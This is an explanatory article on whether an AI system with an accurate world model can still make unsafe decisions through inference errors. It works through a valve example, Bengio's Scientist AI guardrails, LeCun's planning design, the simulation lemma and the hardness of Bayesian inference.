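# Whether an accurate world model is enough for safe decisions, or inference must also be reliable

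## World models, inference and the judgement that an action is safe

A world model is an AI system's internal representation of which outcomes are likely to follow each action in each situation. Before it acts, a system that judges actions by their consequences has to use its world model to compute an answer, such as the probability that a given action will hurt someone. This computation is called inference. The world model may be false (a model error), or the system may give an answer that its own world model does not imply (an inference error). Researchers disagree about whether inference errors would still be a serious danger in a system with an accurate world model.

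The idea of a world model is older than the field of AI. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could use it to try out alternatives and act on the best one. Several research communities now use the term differently. In *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey preprint, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that a computer-vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its generated frames look, while a reinforcement-learning researcher asks whether it improves performance on a task. Their core definition, which is the useful one here, is that a world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action.

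### The parts of the decision

Suppose an AI system is about to open a valve in a chemical plant. Its world model predicts how the valve, pipes and pressure will probably behave. To judge whether opening the valve is acceptable, the system also needs a specification, a statement of what counts as harm, because a prediction about pressure doesn't include which outcomes are bad. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) base their whole approach to safety on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which checks whether the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

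Since almost no action has a harm probability of exactly zero, somebody also has to choose a threshold. In *AI Scientists*, the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio proposes rejecting any action whose probability of major harm exceeds a tiny threshold chosen by humans. Such a check is called a guardrail. The design still includes one in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director. The release describes a predictor that estimates probabilities and a guardrail that withholds any answer it rates as too risky.

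A planner searches for a good action by querying the world model, so Chu and colleagues exclude it from their definition of a world model. The separation matters because a system can predict well and still choose badly. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the safety literature, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat incorrect predictions and unsafe choices of action as different failures, and conclude that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety. They give the example of a robot near a partly hidden obstacle. The robot's internal state loses track of the obstacle, the model predicts a clear path, the planner picks that path, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. Only some of these failures involve inference, so the example supports their general conclusion better than it supports any claim about inference.

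### The probability of harm

Data rarely single out one account of the world. In practice many accounts fit, and they can disagree about whether an action is dangerous. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, treat harm as a yes-or-no event and describe a system that averages over the competing accounts. In simplified notation the probability of harm is

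P(harm | a, D) = Σ_H P(H | D) × P(harm | a, H)

Here a is the action being considered and D is all the data so far. Each H is a hypothesis, a complete candidate account of how the world works, including the hidden facts of the case at hand. P(H | D) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the data. It is proportional to how plausible the hypothesis was before the data came in, multiplied by how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. P(harm | a, H) is the probability that the action would cause harm if the hypothesis were true. The Σ means that these two probabilities are multiplied together for each hypothesis and the results are added up.

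The specification enters through P(harm | a, H). In the simplest setting that Bengio and colleagues describe, the system computes this term by multiplying the probability of reaching each state that might follow the action by the probability that the state counts as harmful, then adding the products. This sum is nested inside the sum over H.

The formula also assumes that the choice of action carries no information about which hypothesis is true. This assumption is usually harmless, but it fails when whoever proposes the action knows something the system doesn't. If a saboteur who has inspected the plant asks for the valve to be opened, the request is evidence about the plant, and the posterior should reflect it.

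### A valve with two hidden faults

Suppose the valve can have two faults, a blocked vent and a cracked seal. Each is present with probability 10%, independently of the other, so there are four hypotheses about which faults are present. Neither fault causes trouble alone, but if both are present, opening the valve causes an explosion.

| State of the valve | Posterior probability | Chance of explosion if opened | Contribution to the risk |
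| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fault | 81% | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked vent only | 9% | 0 | 0 |
| Cracked seal only | 9% | 0 | 0 |
| Both faults | 1% | 100% | 1% |

The exact risk is 1%. With a threshold of one in a thousand, the guardrail should block the action.

Suppose a reasoner saves effort by following only the most probable state, which is "no fault", at 81%. There is no explosion without a fault, so the reasoner reports zero risk and the valve opens. The model is right, since every number in the table is correct, but the answer is wrong. Measuring the fault rates more carefully would not help. This is a small example of a confidently wrong prediction about the harm an action could yield, which Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* lists among the things that would be unacceptable from a superintelligent system.

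The shortcut is a real one. In the Bayesian-oracle paper, Bengio and colleagues mention it as the simplest stand-in for the posterior, a single estimate placed on the posterior's highest point, or mode. Bengio and Hu, in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, even define inference as finding modes of the distribution over solutions, given a query and some knowledge. For many questions that is sensible. Somebody who wants a recipe for brioche needs one good recipe. But a risk estimate depends on the weight of everything that isn't the mode, and in the valve example all of the danger sits there. (Bengio and Hu do go on to ask for a distribution over answers instead of a single best guess, so they are not recommending the valve reasoner's method.)

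### Why exact sums are out of reach

With four hypotheses, anyone can do the sum by hand, but each extra yes-or-no unknown doubles the number of hypotheses. Thirty unknowns give about a billion cases, which a computer can get through quickly. A hundred give about 10^30, which would take a computer checking a billion cases per second about 40 trillion years. A real plant has more than a hundred things that might be wrong with it, and many of them can vary in severity.

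The difficulty of inference also depends on the direction of the question. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of rain and wet grass. It may be easy to compute the probability that the grass is wet, given that it is raining. It is harder to compute the probability of rain, given that the grass is wet, because exact inference has to sum over every other possible cause, such as snow, sleet or a sprinkler left on, even though the question mentions none of them.

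Sometimes a problem's structure makes an exact calculation easier. Because the valve's faults are independent, one can multiply 10% by 10% and skip the table. Engineers use the same shortcut in fault trees, diagrams that trace how component failures combine into an accident. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most 1 in n, and the failures are independent, the combined rate is at most 1 in n². That bound is no longer guaranteed if a flood could disable both components at once, because the failures are then not independent. Many useful models have enough structure for exact answers, but under standard assumptions, hardness theorems from computer science rule out a fast exact method that works for every model.

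In the board game Go, an accurate world model is far simpler than the inference needed to play well. In *Superintelligent Agents*, which proposes a system called Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues point out that the world model for Go is nine rules, about a page of code. Nobody can compute perfect play from those rules, and strong approximate play takes a comparatively large neural network. Similarly, they note that physics has short equations whose consequences can only be worked out by simulations that take a lot of computation. They say the pattern that inference generally needs more computation than the model "probably has an explanation", but they don't claim to have proved it. Go also suits their argument because its rules are fixed and known. For a chemical plant or an economy, getting the model right is a large problem too.

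### What systems do instead

Every practical system therefore uses some kind of approximate inference, a method that estimates the answer because computing it exactly would take too long.

In one family of methods, the system samples hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability and counts how often the action leads to harm. In the valve example, twenty samples would miss the double fault about 82% of the time, while a hundred thousand would give an estimate very close to 1%. Sampling directly from a complicated posterior is often impossible, so Markov chain Monte Carlo methods move step by step from one hypothesis to a neighbouring one, spending more time where the probability is higher. Bengio and colleagues consider these methods often slow and inaccurate, partly because the walk has difficulty moving between regions of high probability.

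Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution. The designer picks a family of distributions that are easy to compute with, and an optimization procedure adjusts the parameters until it finds the member closest to the posterior by some measure. The approximation loses any feature of the posterior that the family cannot express. Suppose the valve's two faults always occur together, because one leak causes both, and they occur 10% of the time. A distribution that treats the faults as independent can give each fault the correct 10% probability but will still put the risk of explosion at 1% instead of 10%.

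Tree search suits decisions that unfold over many steps. The search starts from the present situation and branches for each available action and each possible response. Since the branches multiply at every step, the program expands the ones that look promising and uses rough estimates for the rest. AlphaGo, the program that became superhuman at Go, combined this kind of search with neural networks. The program never visits most of the tree, so the quality of its answer depends on how well it predicts which parts it can ignore.

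Amortized inference does much of the work in advance. Designers train a neural network on a very large number of questions, and it then produces answers almost at once. Bengio and Hu compare this to a scientist who spends two decades on practice problems and becomes much faster at hard questions in her area. The world model can itself generate the training questions, so their number depends on the available computing power rather than the amount of real data. The network will also answer questions that its training prepared it for badly. Designers can add search or step-by-step reasoning when the network is used to refine its first answer.

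In most large language models, a single network serves as both the world model and the inference machine, which Bengio and Hu describe as "one and the same". When such a model gives a wrong answer about harm, it can be hard to tell whether the error came from what the network had learned or from how it used what it had learned.

### Two meanings of "inference"

Statisticians often use "inference" to mean learning a model from data, or computing P(H | D). The word can also mean using an existing model to answer questions. Bengio, in *AI Scientists*, assigns these two tasks to different neural networks. One estimates P(theory | data) and so supplies the world model. The other estimates P(answer | question, data) and is trained using the first network.

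Whether an accurate world model is enough for safe decisions is mainly a question about inference, meaning what can still go wrong when a system that has learned well uses its model to answer questions. The distinction between model errors and inference errors is not always clear. If a network that approximates the posterior drops a plausible hypothesis, this could be called a bad model or bad inference, depending on what "accurate model" means.

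At least in the valve example, working out the present state of affairs is part of answering the question, because the general facts about faults are known and the only unknown is what is wrong with this valve. Dalrymple and colleagues make the related point that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply. Those facts have to be inferred from observation.

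### What "suffice" could mean

People who say that a good model suffices, or that it doesn't, may have different standards in mind.

The most lenient standard is safety in the limit of unlimited computing. In the Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that their training method would converge on the correct probabilities as computing power grows. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, stresses that this requires unlimited computation but not unlimited data. In the valve example, sampling meets the standard because its estimate settles at 1% with enough draws, while the reasoner that follows the most probable state fails because its estimate would be zero on any computer. Convergence in the limit does not establish how large the error is on real hardware. Bengio and colleagues concede that finite computing leaves "room for unexpected behavior",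 which they hope to contain with confidence intervals and guardrails.

A second standard is safety on average, over the situations that the system will typically meet. Testing can provide evidence of this. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. Its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, so long as conditions stay the same. This is not certain, because a vehicle that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of a clean test. A bad method can also do well on average, as the valve reasoner does when its forecast of "no explosion" comes true for 99 valves out of every 100.

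The strictest standard is safety in the worst case, which requires the system to get every situation right, including rare ones and those an adversary has searched for. The strongest guarantee Dalrymple and colleagues discuss is a worst-case guarantee, a formal proof that the system meets its specification for all inputs, relative to the world model. A single valve with both faults is enough for the valve reasoner to fail this standard.

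## The view that an accurate world model is enough

Few researchers claim outright that inference doesn't matter. The best case for relying on the world model combines several arguments from people who were mostly defending other claims. One of them, Bengio, rejects the conclusion.

### A planner with built-in guardrails

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on deep learning, comes closest to holding the view. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposes an agent that plans as follows:

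1. A perception module estimates the present state of the world from the sensors.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that those actions would lead to.
4. A cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, repeating steps 3 and 4 until it has a low-cost plan.
6. The agent carries out the first action or first few actions, then observes the result and plans again.

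Control engineers have long used this procedure, which they call model-predictive control. In LeCun's version, the agent learns the world model and part of the cost. The modules are also differentiable, so the actor can calculate how a small change in each action would change the total cost and doesn't have to try changes at random.

The cost has two parts. One is a critic, which the agent trains from experience to predict future costs. The other is the intrinsic cost, which is hard-wired and includes the safety terms. LeCun's examples for a robot include costs for dangerous temperatures and for wielding dangerous tools. *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, a summary by his then employer, Meta AI, adds the violation of "hard-coded behavioral constraints". LeCun wants the intrinsic cost protected from both learning and outside modification, because changes to it could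 make the agent drift towards bad behaviour.

LeCun expects planning with guardrails to work better than the fine-tuning used to make large language models behave. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation with James Manyika (2026), he argues that fine-tuning covers the common questions but leaves a long tail of others, on which a model that seemed smart can produce nonsense. A planner can work out what to do in a situation it has never faced. It also scores the predicted consequences against its guardrails every time it plans, so it doesn't need separate training for each dangerous situation. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he asks for systems that are "controllable and safe by design".

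LeCun has repeated the claim in exchanges with both of his fellow laureates. When Hinton proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, LeCun agreed. Crest Africa reports that he called this a simplified version of his own idea, that developers should hardwire AI systems to pursue only the objectives people give them, "subject to guardrails" such as "don't run people over". In February 2026 he answered a talk in Delhi in which Bengio had recommended systems that make predictions without having goals. LeCun's post, reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), instead recommends systems that have goals and that, by construction, "*must* abide by the safety guardrail constraints". He still expects some risk to remain. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he compares it to the risk of air travel, where safety depends on careful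 engineering and regulation.

The construction guarantees that if the world model predicts a plan will run somebody over, the plan gets a high cost and the actor looks for another. A weak search then mostly makes the agent less useful, because the agent might settle for a slow route but not for one it predicts will hurt someone. This is a good reason to put most of the effort into the world model, and LeCun considers designing and training it the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades.

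But the argument assumes that the planner checks the right predictions. In LeCun's third step, the world model simulates one or several *likely* sequences of states. An agent that simulated only the likely states of the valve would miss the double fault. LeCun notes that he simplified the steps by giving each action a single outcome, and he wants the world model to represent several. But somebody still has to decide how many outcomes the agent simulates, and which ones.

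The 2022 design also adds safety costs to task costs in a weighted sum. The hard-wired functions are fixed, but another module can change their weights from task to task. A plan that lowers task cost by five units and raises safety cost by three would therefore beat a safer plan. LeCun's more recent statements describe the guardrails as constraints, which would rule that plan out however much it lowered task cost.

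The agent also does not always plan. Planning occupies its only world model, so in LeCun's design the agent trains another network to imitate the planner's choices, which he describes as a form of amortized inference. When the agent acts on this network's output alone, it does not use the world model or the cost to check the action first. Whether it stays within a guardrail then depends on how well the network learned to imitate the planner.

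LeCun also recognizes that planning can be hard. He told Manyika that the early AI pioneers who hoped to solve every problem by search hadn't realized that search is "intractable most of the time". He seems to think that AI mainly lacks good world models and that safety can be engineered around them, which is a weaker claim than saying that inference errors are harmless.

### How a small model error grows

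The simulation lemma, a result in reinforcement learning that goes back to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, gives the view some mathematical support. It bounds how much an agent can lose by planning with a slightly wrong model.

Suppose the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. A reward t steps away is multiplied by g^t, where the discount factor g is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. The maximum total reward for any plan is then 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1−g). This number is also the horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead matter. With g = 0.99, both the maximum and the horizon are 100.

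Let e be the model's error per step in total variation, meaning that for any situation and action, the model's probability for any set of next states differs from the true probability by at most e. Assume that the agent knows the rewards exactly, and that its planner picks a plan worth at most d less than the best plan when both are valued using the model.

Start with a single fixed plan, and let Δ be the largest gap between its true value and its value in the model, over all starting states. Part of the gap comes from the next step. The model may put up to e of the probability on the wrong states, and two states can differ in value by at most 1/(1−g), so after discounting this contributes at most ge/(1−g). The rest comes from all the later steps, where the same gap appears again, discounted once. Therefore

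Δ ≤ ge/(1−g) + gΔ, which gives Δ ≤ ge/(1−g)²

Now compare the plan that the agent picks with the plan that is truly best. The model may underrate the best plan by up to Δ and overrate the chosen plan by up to Δ. In between, the planner may give up d. Adding these together gives

loss ≤ 2ge/(1−g)² + d

With g = 0.99 and e = 0.001, the first term is 19.8 out of a maximum of 100. An error of a tenth of a percentage point per step can therefore cost almost a fifth of everything the agent could have earned. The same per-step error matters much more over longer horizons:

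| Discount g | Horizon in steps | Maximum value | Model term when e = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 19.8 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,998 |

In the last row the limit exceeds the maximum value, so it no longer guarantees anything.

These figures are upper limits, but they aren't very loose for a single plan. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it crashes and nothing afterwards. It has a one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing at each step, and its world model leaves crashes out. With g = 0.99, the plan is worth 100 according to the model, but its true value is about 91. The gap is about 9, and the upper limit from the formula for Δ is 9.9.

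The lemma gives a reason to concentrate on the model, because its bound multiplies the model's error, e, by the horizon but counts the planner's error, d, only once. Even with a perfect model, though, the bound allows a loss as large as d, and the lemma does not show that d is small. It therefore supports relying on a perfect model only if the planner also comes close to the best plan in that model.

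The term d appears only once partly because it is defined for the whole plan. Suppose that at every step the planner picks an action whose long-run value is up to 0.1 below the best available. These shortfalls can add up to 0.1/(1−g), or 10 when g = 0.99, so the total loss from planning errors can grow with the horizon too.

A small d can also allow a plan that risks catastrophe. If an explosion would wipe out the full value of 100, a plan with an immediate 1% chance of explosion loses only 1 on average, so a planner with d = 1 could choose it.

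### Computing power and missing data

Another argument for the view is that more computation can reduce an inference error, while fixing a model error may require data that nobody has.

In 2023, Bengio wrote in *AI Scientists* that the answers of his proposed neural networks are guaranteed to approach the ideal Bayesian answers as developers increase the networks' size and training time. If he is right, inference errors should shrink as computers improve, even without new observations.

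In the valve example, a computer that draws 10,000 states from the correct posterior will typically estimate the 1% risk to within about a tenth of a percentage point. A million draws narrow this to about a hundredth. But suppose corrosion tends to cause both faults at once, so 5% of valves have the double fault, and the world model has missed this. More draws will then only make the 1% estimate more precise, and finding the mistake requires inspecting real valves.

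Testing for rare failures can take an impractical number of trials. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a million trials, an engineer needs about three million trials without a failure. Some facts can't be learned even from unlimited observation. Bengio points out that an infinite dataset would still be compatible with many causal theories unless it included experiments on every possible cause, and some of those experiments, such as moving the sun, are impossible.

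Developers of world models have trouble finding data. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that the ideal data would be first-person videos of mundane tasks, which are much scarcer than text, and that startups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model startup Odyssey, told the magazine that current general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", comparing them to a language model from 2019.

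The argument has two weaknesses. One is that convergence in the limit guarantees nothing about the size of the error on real hardware.

The other weakness is that "model error" can mean different things. If an accurate world model is one that matches reality, then missing data are a serious obstacle. But a system that averages over competing theories, as Bengio proposes, can have the correct posterior while knowing very little. Missing data then make it uncertain, and its guardrail will block actions that are dangerous under some plausible theory. For a given prior and dataset, getting the posterior right is a computing problem. The contrast between plentiful computing and scarce data therefore supports the view only if "accurate" means matching reality.

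### Robots with wrong world models

Robotics provides recent evidence that learned world models can be the weak part of a safety system. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) studies safety filters, which check each action a robot is about to take. The world model predicts the next state, and a second network gives that state a safety value. This value is an estimate of how close the robot will come to failure even if it acts as safely as possible from then on. If the value is too low, the filter replaces the action with a backup. The second network learns its values from episodes that the world model simulates, so it can inherit the world model's mistakes.

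Some existing filters look for indirect signs that the world model is unreliable. UNISafe compares several predictors and treats disagreement between them as a sign that the situation is unfamiliar. ACoFi checks whether the safety values are consistent with one another. Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each prediction with what the robot observes a moment later. It uses a running record of the errors to draw a region around the next prediction, and judges the action by the lowest safety value in that region. The region grows when recent predictions have been inaccurate, up to a fixed maximum.

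In a simple simulation, Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 drives, then added a slippery zone that made the car go 1.5 times as fast. The existing filters let the car hit an obstacle. UNISafe's predictors were all wrong in the same way, so their predictions stayed similar until the collision. The new filter detected the jump in prediction error and steered the car away in time.

The researchers then had a real robot arm use a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They ran four filters on replays of recorded throws, 480 runs in all, and counted how many failed throws each filter rescued. All four rescued a significant number when conditions matched the training data. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, two of the existing filters prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter still worked well. In a third test, the world model received camera images that were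 ten steps (about two-thirds of a second) old, and the best existing filter rescued half as many throws as the new one.

These results show that an inaccurate world model can make a safety check fail without warning. They are weaker evidence that an accurate one would be enough. Cao and Bansal never tested a perfect model with a poor inference method, so their experiments don't show how much harm poor inference would do by itself. The experiments also can't always separate model errors from inference errors. In a simulated task where an arm had to avoid knocking over a vase, Cao and Bansal attribute a late intervention to natural errors in the world model, but the network that computes safety values is also an approximation and could have contributed.

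Cao and Bansal left the world model as it was and changed how the filter uses the model's predictions, which raised computing time from about 18 to about 40 milliseconds per step. More cautious reasoning from the same flawed model prevented many of the failures, although they offer no formal guarantee of safety.

### Good decisions from a single sample

Even if inference stays rough, it might be good enough for making decisions. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) make the best-known argument for this about people, in *One and Done?*. Psychologists had found that people's judgements match Bayesian predictions on average, while each individual seems to rely on only one or a few samples from the posterior. For example, when more than a hundred people learned to sort objects into two categories, each person appeared to use one or a few sorting rules, and rules appeared in proportion to their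 probability. Vul and colleagues asked whether relying on so few samples is sensible when thinking takes time.

Suppose a person must choose between two actions, one of which is right. Let p be the probability, given everything the person knows, that the better bet is right. An ideal reasoner always takes the better bet and succeeds with probability p. A sampler imagines k possible states of the world, drawn from the posterior, and picks the action that is right in most of them. With one sample, it succeeds with probability p² + (1−p)², which is 58% when p is 70%.

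If p varies across choices and is equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 100%, the ideal reasoner is right 75% of the time and a coin-flipper 50%. The sampler is right about 67% of the time with one sample and 70% with three. Most of the benefit comes from the first sample because choosing the better action doesn't require knowing p accurately.

Taking a single sample looks even better once time is counted. Suppose each sample takes one second, each action takes five, and the person gains a point for a right choice and loses one for a wrong one. In four minutes, somebody who takes one sample per choice makes 40 choices and gains about 13 points on average, while somebody who takes three makes 30 choices and gains 12. Vul and colleagues found that with these payoffs a single sample is best whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling. They also tried rules that stop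 sampling once the evidence is strong enough, and the best number of samples stayed very low.

So a reasoner with an accurate model can sometimes use crude inference and still decide nearly as well. But Vul and colleagues assume that the samples come from the correct posterior, and even one such sample can be hard to get when the world model is complicated.

The calculation also counts every mistake as equally bad, which suits a choice between two roads to the airport better than a decision about opening the valve. A single sample from the valve's posterior misses the double fault 99% of the time, and many quick correct decisions may not make up for an explosion. Vul and colleagues themselves cite advice from a standard statistics textbook that 100 samples are often enough, but 2,500 or more may be needed to avoid discounting rare events.

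## The view that inference is a separate source of catastrophic error

Bengio agrees that an AI system needs a good world model but argues that this is not enough to make its decisions safe. In his view, a system with an accurate world model can still compute a badly wrong probability of harm. Since 2023, his writings have become more specific about which of these errors are dangerous and what might prevent them.

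### Short rules and a large network

Bengio and Hu express the idea as an equation, "Reasoning = Knowledge + Inference", where knowledge is the world model and inference is the search for answers that fit it. Their main example is again Go, which has short rules but takes a very large network to play at champion level.

Bengio and Hu argue that different things limit the world model and the inference network. The world model has to be learned from a limited amount of real data, and a network too large for that data can overfit, meaning that it fits accidents of the data and then does badly on new cases. They therefore want the world model to be compact. They want the inference network to be as large as possible, because the world model can supply it with unlimited practice questions. A single network trained to do both jobs has to meet both requirements at once, and they suspect that this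 is one reason large language models fail to generalize as people do. They also cite the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that found tasks on which larger models did worse. This is weak support, because the evidence dates from 2023 or earlier and a merged design is only one possible cause.

The Go example refutes the strongest version of the view that a good model is enough. A program that has the rules of Go has a perfect world model, so every losing move it makes from a winning position is an inference error. But losing at Go is not a catastrophe, and larger networks and longer searches generally improve play, although people have found ways to beat superhuman Go programs. To show that inference errors are a separate danger, Bengio must also show that some are hard to notice and lead to serious harm.

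### A separate inference machine

In the Scientist AI paper of 2025, Bengio and colleagues work out in more detail the two-network design that Bengio had outlined in 2023:

1. The world model generates theories about causes and effects, ideally in proportion to their posterior probabilities, together with values for the variables in each theory.
2. These samples become training examples for the second network, the inference machine, which learns to estimate the probability of some statements given others.
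3. Once trained, the inference machine answers questions directly, and on a difficult one it can take extra time to generate explanations that improve its first estimate.

In the valve example, the world model would generate many imaginary valves, and the inference machine would learn to estimate the chance of an explosion from whatever an inspector had reported. The practice set could include thousands of double faults even if none had ever been recorded in a real valve. Bengio and colleagues consider this a major advantage over learning from real data alone, in which rare and dangerous situations hardly appear. They compare it to AlphaGo, which surpassed human players by training on games it generated from the rules. A program that only imitated expert games could at most have learned to play like the best humans.

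The design also gives training a definite target. Researchers cannot compute the exact posterior, but they can often compare two theories by multiplying each one's prior probability by the probability it assigns to the data. Bengio's laboratory developed generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, a family of training methods that adjust a network until it generates theories in proportion to these products. If the proportions were exactly right for every theory, the network would have the correct posterior. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have so far tried these methods only on theories in narrow domains, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems.

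Bengio and colleagues say that the inference machine is approximate and that its outputs "will not be perfect". Some of its errors can get back into the world model. To weigh a theory, the system has to know how probable the theory makes the data. For a detailed theory, this is difficult to infer, and they expect the inference machine to estimate it. When a theory's consequences take a lot of computation to work out, the machine will tend to underestimate how well the theory fits the data, so the theory will get less weight than it deserves.

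Bengio and colleagues think this tendency can be useful. Quantum physics is in principle the better theory of a large molecule, but nobody can compute its consequences exactly, so scientists rely on approximate theories from chemistry. The same tendency could be dangerous in a safety system, where a true account of a hazard might lose most of its weight just because it is hard to compute with. Developers who wanted an accurate world model from this design would first need fairly good inference.

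### Three kinds of error

In his February 2024 essay, Bengio distinguishes three kinds of error that a network can make when estimating the probabilities of hypotheses. It may give a plausible hypothesis almost no probability (a missing mode), treat an incorrect hypothesis as plausible (a spurious mode), or have the right hypotheses with slightly wrong probabilities. These errors can have very different consequences in the earlier valve example, where the true risk is 1% and the guardrail blocks anything above 0.1%.

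| Error | What the network gets wrong | Estimated risk | Guardrail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | 1% | Blocks |
| Slightly wrong probability | Gives the double fault 0.8% | 0.8% | Blocks |
| Spurious mode | Adds an imaginary third fault, with a probability of 5%, that would cause an explosion | About 6% | Blocks |
| Missing mode | Gives the double fault 0.0001% | 0.0001% | Allows |

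Bengio thinks developers can deal with small errors in the estimated probabilities. Further training reduces these errors, and developers can use the errors measured during training to decide how wide a margin to put around each estimate. The guardrail can then use the upper end of the margin.

He is not very worried about spurious modes either. An imaginary hazard may make the system reject a safe action, but the correct hypothesis is still among those it considers and can make it reject a dangerous one. Spurious modes are also comparatively easy to find. Since the network generates the false hypothesis, training can compare it with the data and lower its probability.

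Bengio's argument works for false alarms, but it works for false reassurance only when the spurious hypothesis has little of the total probability. Probabilities have to add up to 100%, so a spurious hypothesis lowers the probability of the others. If the network gives 95% probability to the existence of an imaginary safety device that prevents all explosions, the double fault keeps its correct share of the remaining 5%. The estimated risk then falls from 1% to 0.05%, and the guardrail lets the valve open. The argument also assumes that blocking an action is safe. If the valve is there to relieve pressure, a false alarm could cause the explosion.

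Bengio calls missing modes "the really serious danger". A system that has dropped the only hypothesis in which an action does harm will assign a high probability to the action being safe. He expects this to happen less often with an approximate posterior than with a system that commits to a single hypothesis, but an outside observer could not tell the two failures apart.

Drawing more samples from the network does not help. In the last row of the table, the double fault would appear about once in a million draws. A thousand draws would almost certainly not include it, and a billion would only give a very precise estimate of the network's incorrect probability. Training has the same problem if it corrects the network only on hypotheses that the network proposes, because the network almost never proposes the missing one.

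### Looking for what the network leaves out

Bengio's first remedy is to add a second generator during training, which proposes hypotheses that the main network rates as improbable. The training procedure calculates how much weight each hypothesis deserves and corrects the network where it is wrong. In the valve example, a generator that picks each of the four states equally often proposes the double fault in a quarter of its draws, so training quickly corrects the network's ten-thousandfold underestimate of that fault's probability. With a hundred unknowns, picking at random would take about 10^30 draws to find a particular state, so the generator needs a good way to choose which states to propose.

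Bengio and colleagues concede the point in the 2025 paper. They compare training to a visually impaired person with only an altimeter who is trying to find every mountain in the world. The person can reason from the mountains already found, and may be lucky, but without visiting every spot "there is never any guarantee" of finding them all.

A more directed method is to assume that the action causes harm and ask for a plausible explanation. Bengio compares this to how a worst-case scenario sometimes pops into a person's head and makes them hesitate. Asking why the valve would explode leads straight to the double fault. But Bengio's design uses the same network to answer this question and to estimate the posterior, and he notes that a hypothesis missing from one will be missing from the other.

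Bengio proposes giving the system every theory that humans have written down. The prior favours short descriptions, and the system can specify a published theory briefly by citing it, so these theories start with an advantage. The data would then eliminate the bad ones. Bengio argues that the system would predict any harm that a person could have predicted from a plausible human theory, so its missing modes would be limited to "theories that humans also miss".

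This would be a substantial safeguard, but it has two gaps. First, putting a theory on the list doesn't ensure that it gets the right weight. It follows from the 2025 paper's account of theories that take a lot of computation that a published theory may get very little weight if its consequences are hard to compute. Second, many hazards are particular facts. The engineering literature may well explain that a blocked vent and a cracked seal are dangerous together, but no publication mentions that a particular valve has both. The system still has to consider that combination, among all the others, by inference.

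Bengio also proposes extra search for difficult decisions, as in AlphaGo, to correct errors in a quick first answer. But if the network also decides which possibilities to search, the search may miss the ones the network already underrates. Similarly, if developers calculate the margins of error that work for slightly wrong probabilities from hypotheses the network has examined, those margins can be narrow even when the network has missed something important.

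A mathematical proof that no sufficiently plausible hypothesis predicts harm would settle the matter. Bengio prefers such a proof where one is possible, which depends partly on how hard inference is in principle.

### What the hardness theorems prove

The main theorems concern Bayesian networks, a common way to write down a world model. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows to each variable from the variables that directly influence it, plus a table of its probabilities for every combination of those variables' values. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard (Huggins 2013, *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*). A fast method that worked for every network would therefore also give a fast way to solve a huge class of problems for which nobody has found one. "Fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's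 size. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

The proof encodes a logic puzzle in a world model. In the model, a plant has n switches, each independently on with probability 50%. The plant explodes if every condition on a list holds at once, where a condition might be "switch 4 is on, or switch 7 is off, or switch 9 is on". This world model is short and perfectly accurate. The probability of an explosion is the number of switch settings that meet every condition, divided by 2^n. Anyone who could compute that probability would know whether the puzzle has a solution, and puzzles of this form are among the hardest in the class NP.

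Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximating the answer is, in general, no easier. Huggins distinguishes two kinds of approximation. A relative approximation must be within a certain factor of the true probability, for example no more than twice as large and no less than half. It must therefore be zero when the true probability is zero and above zero otherwise, so even a very loose one shows whether the puzzle has a solution. Dan Roth later showed that relative approximation is as hard as counting all the solutions, which computer scientists believe is much harder than determining whether one exists.

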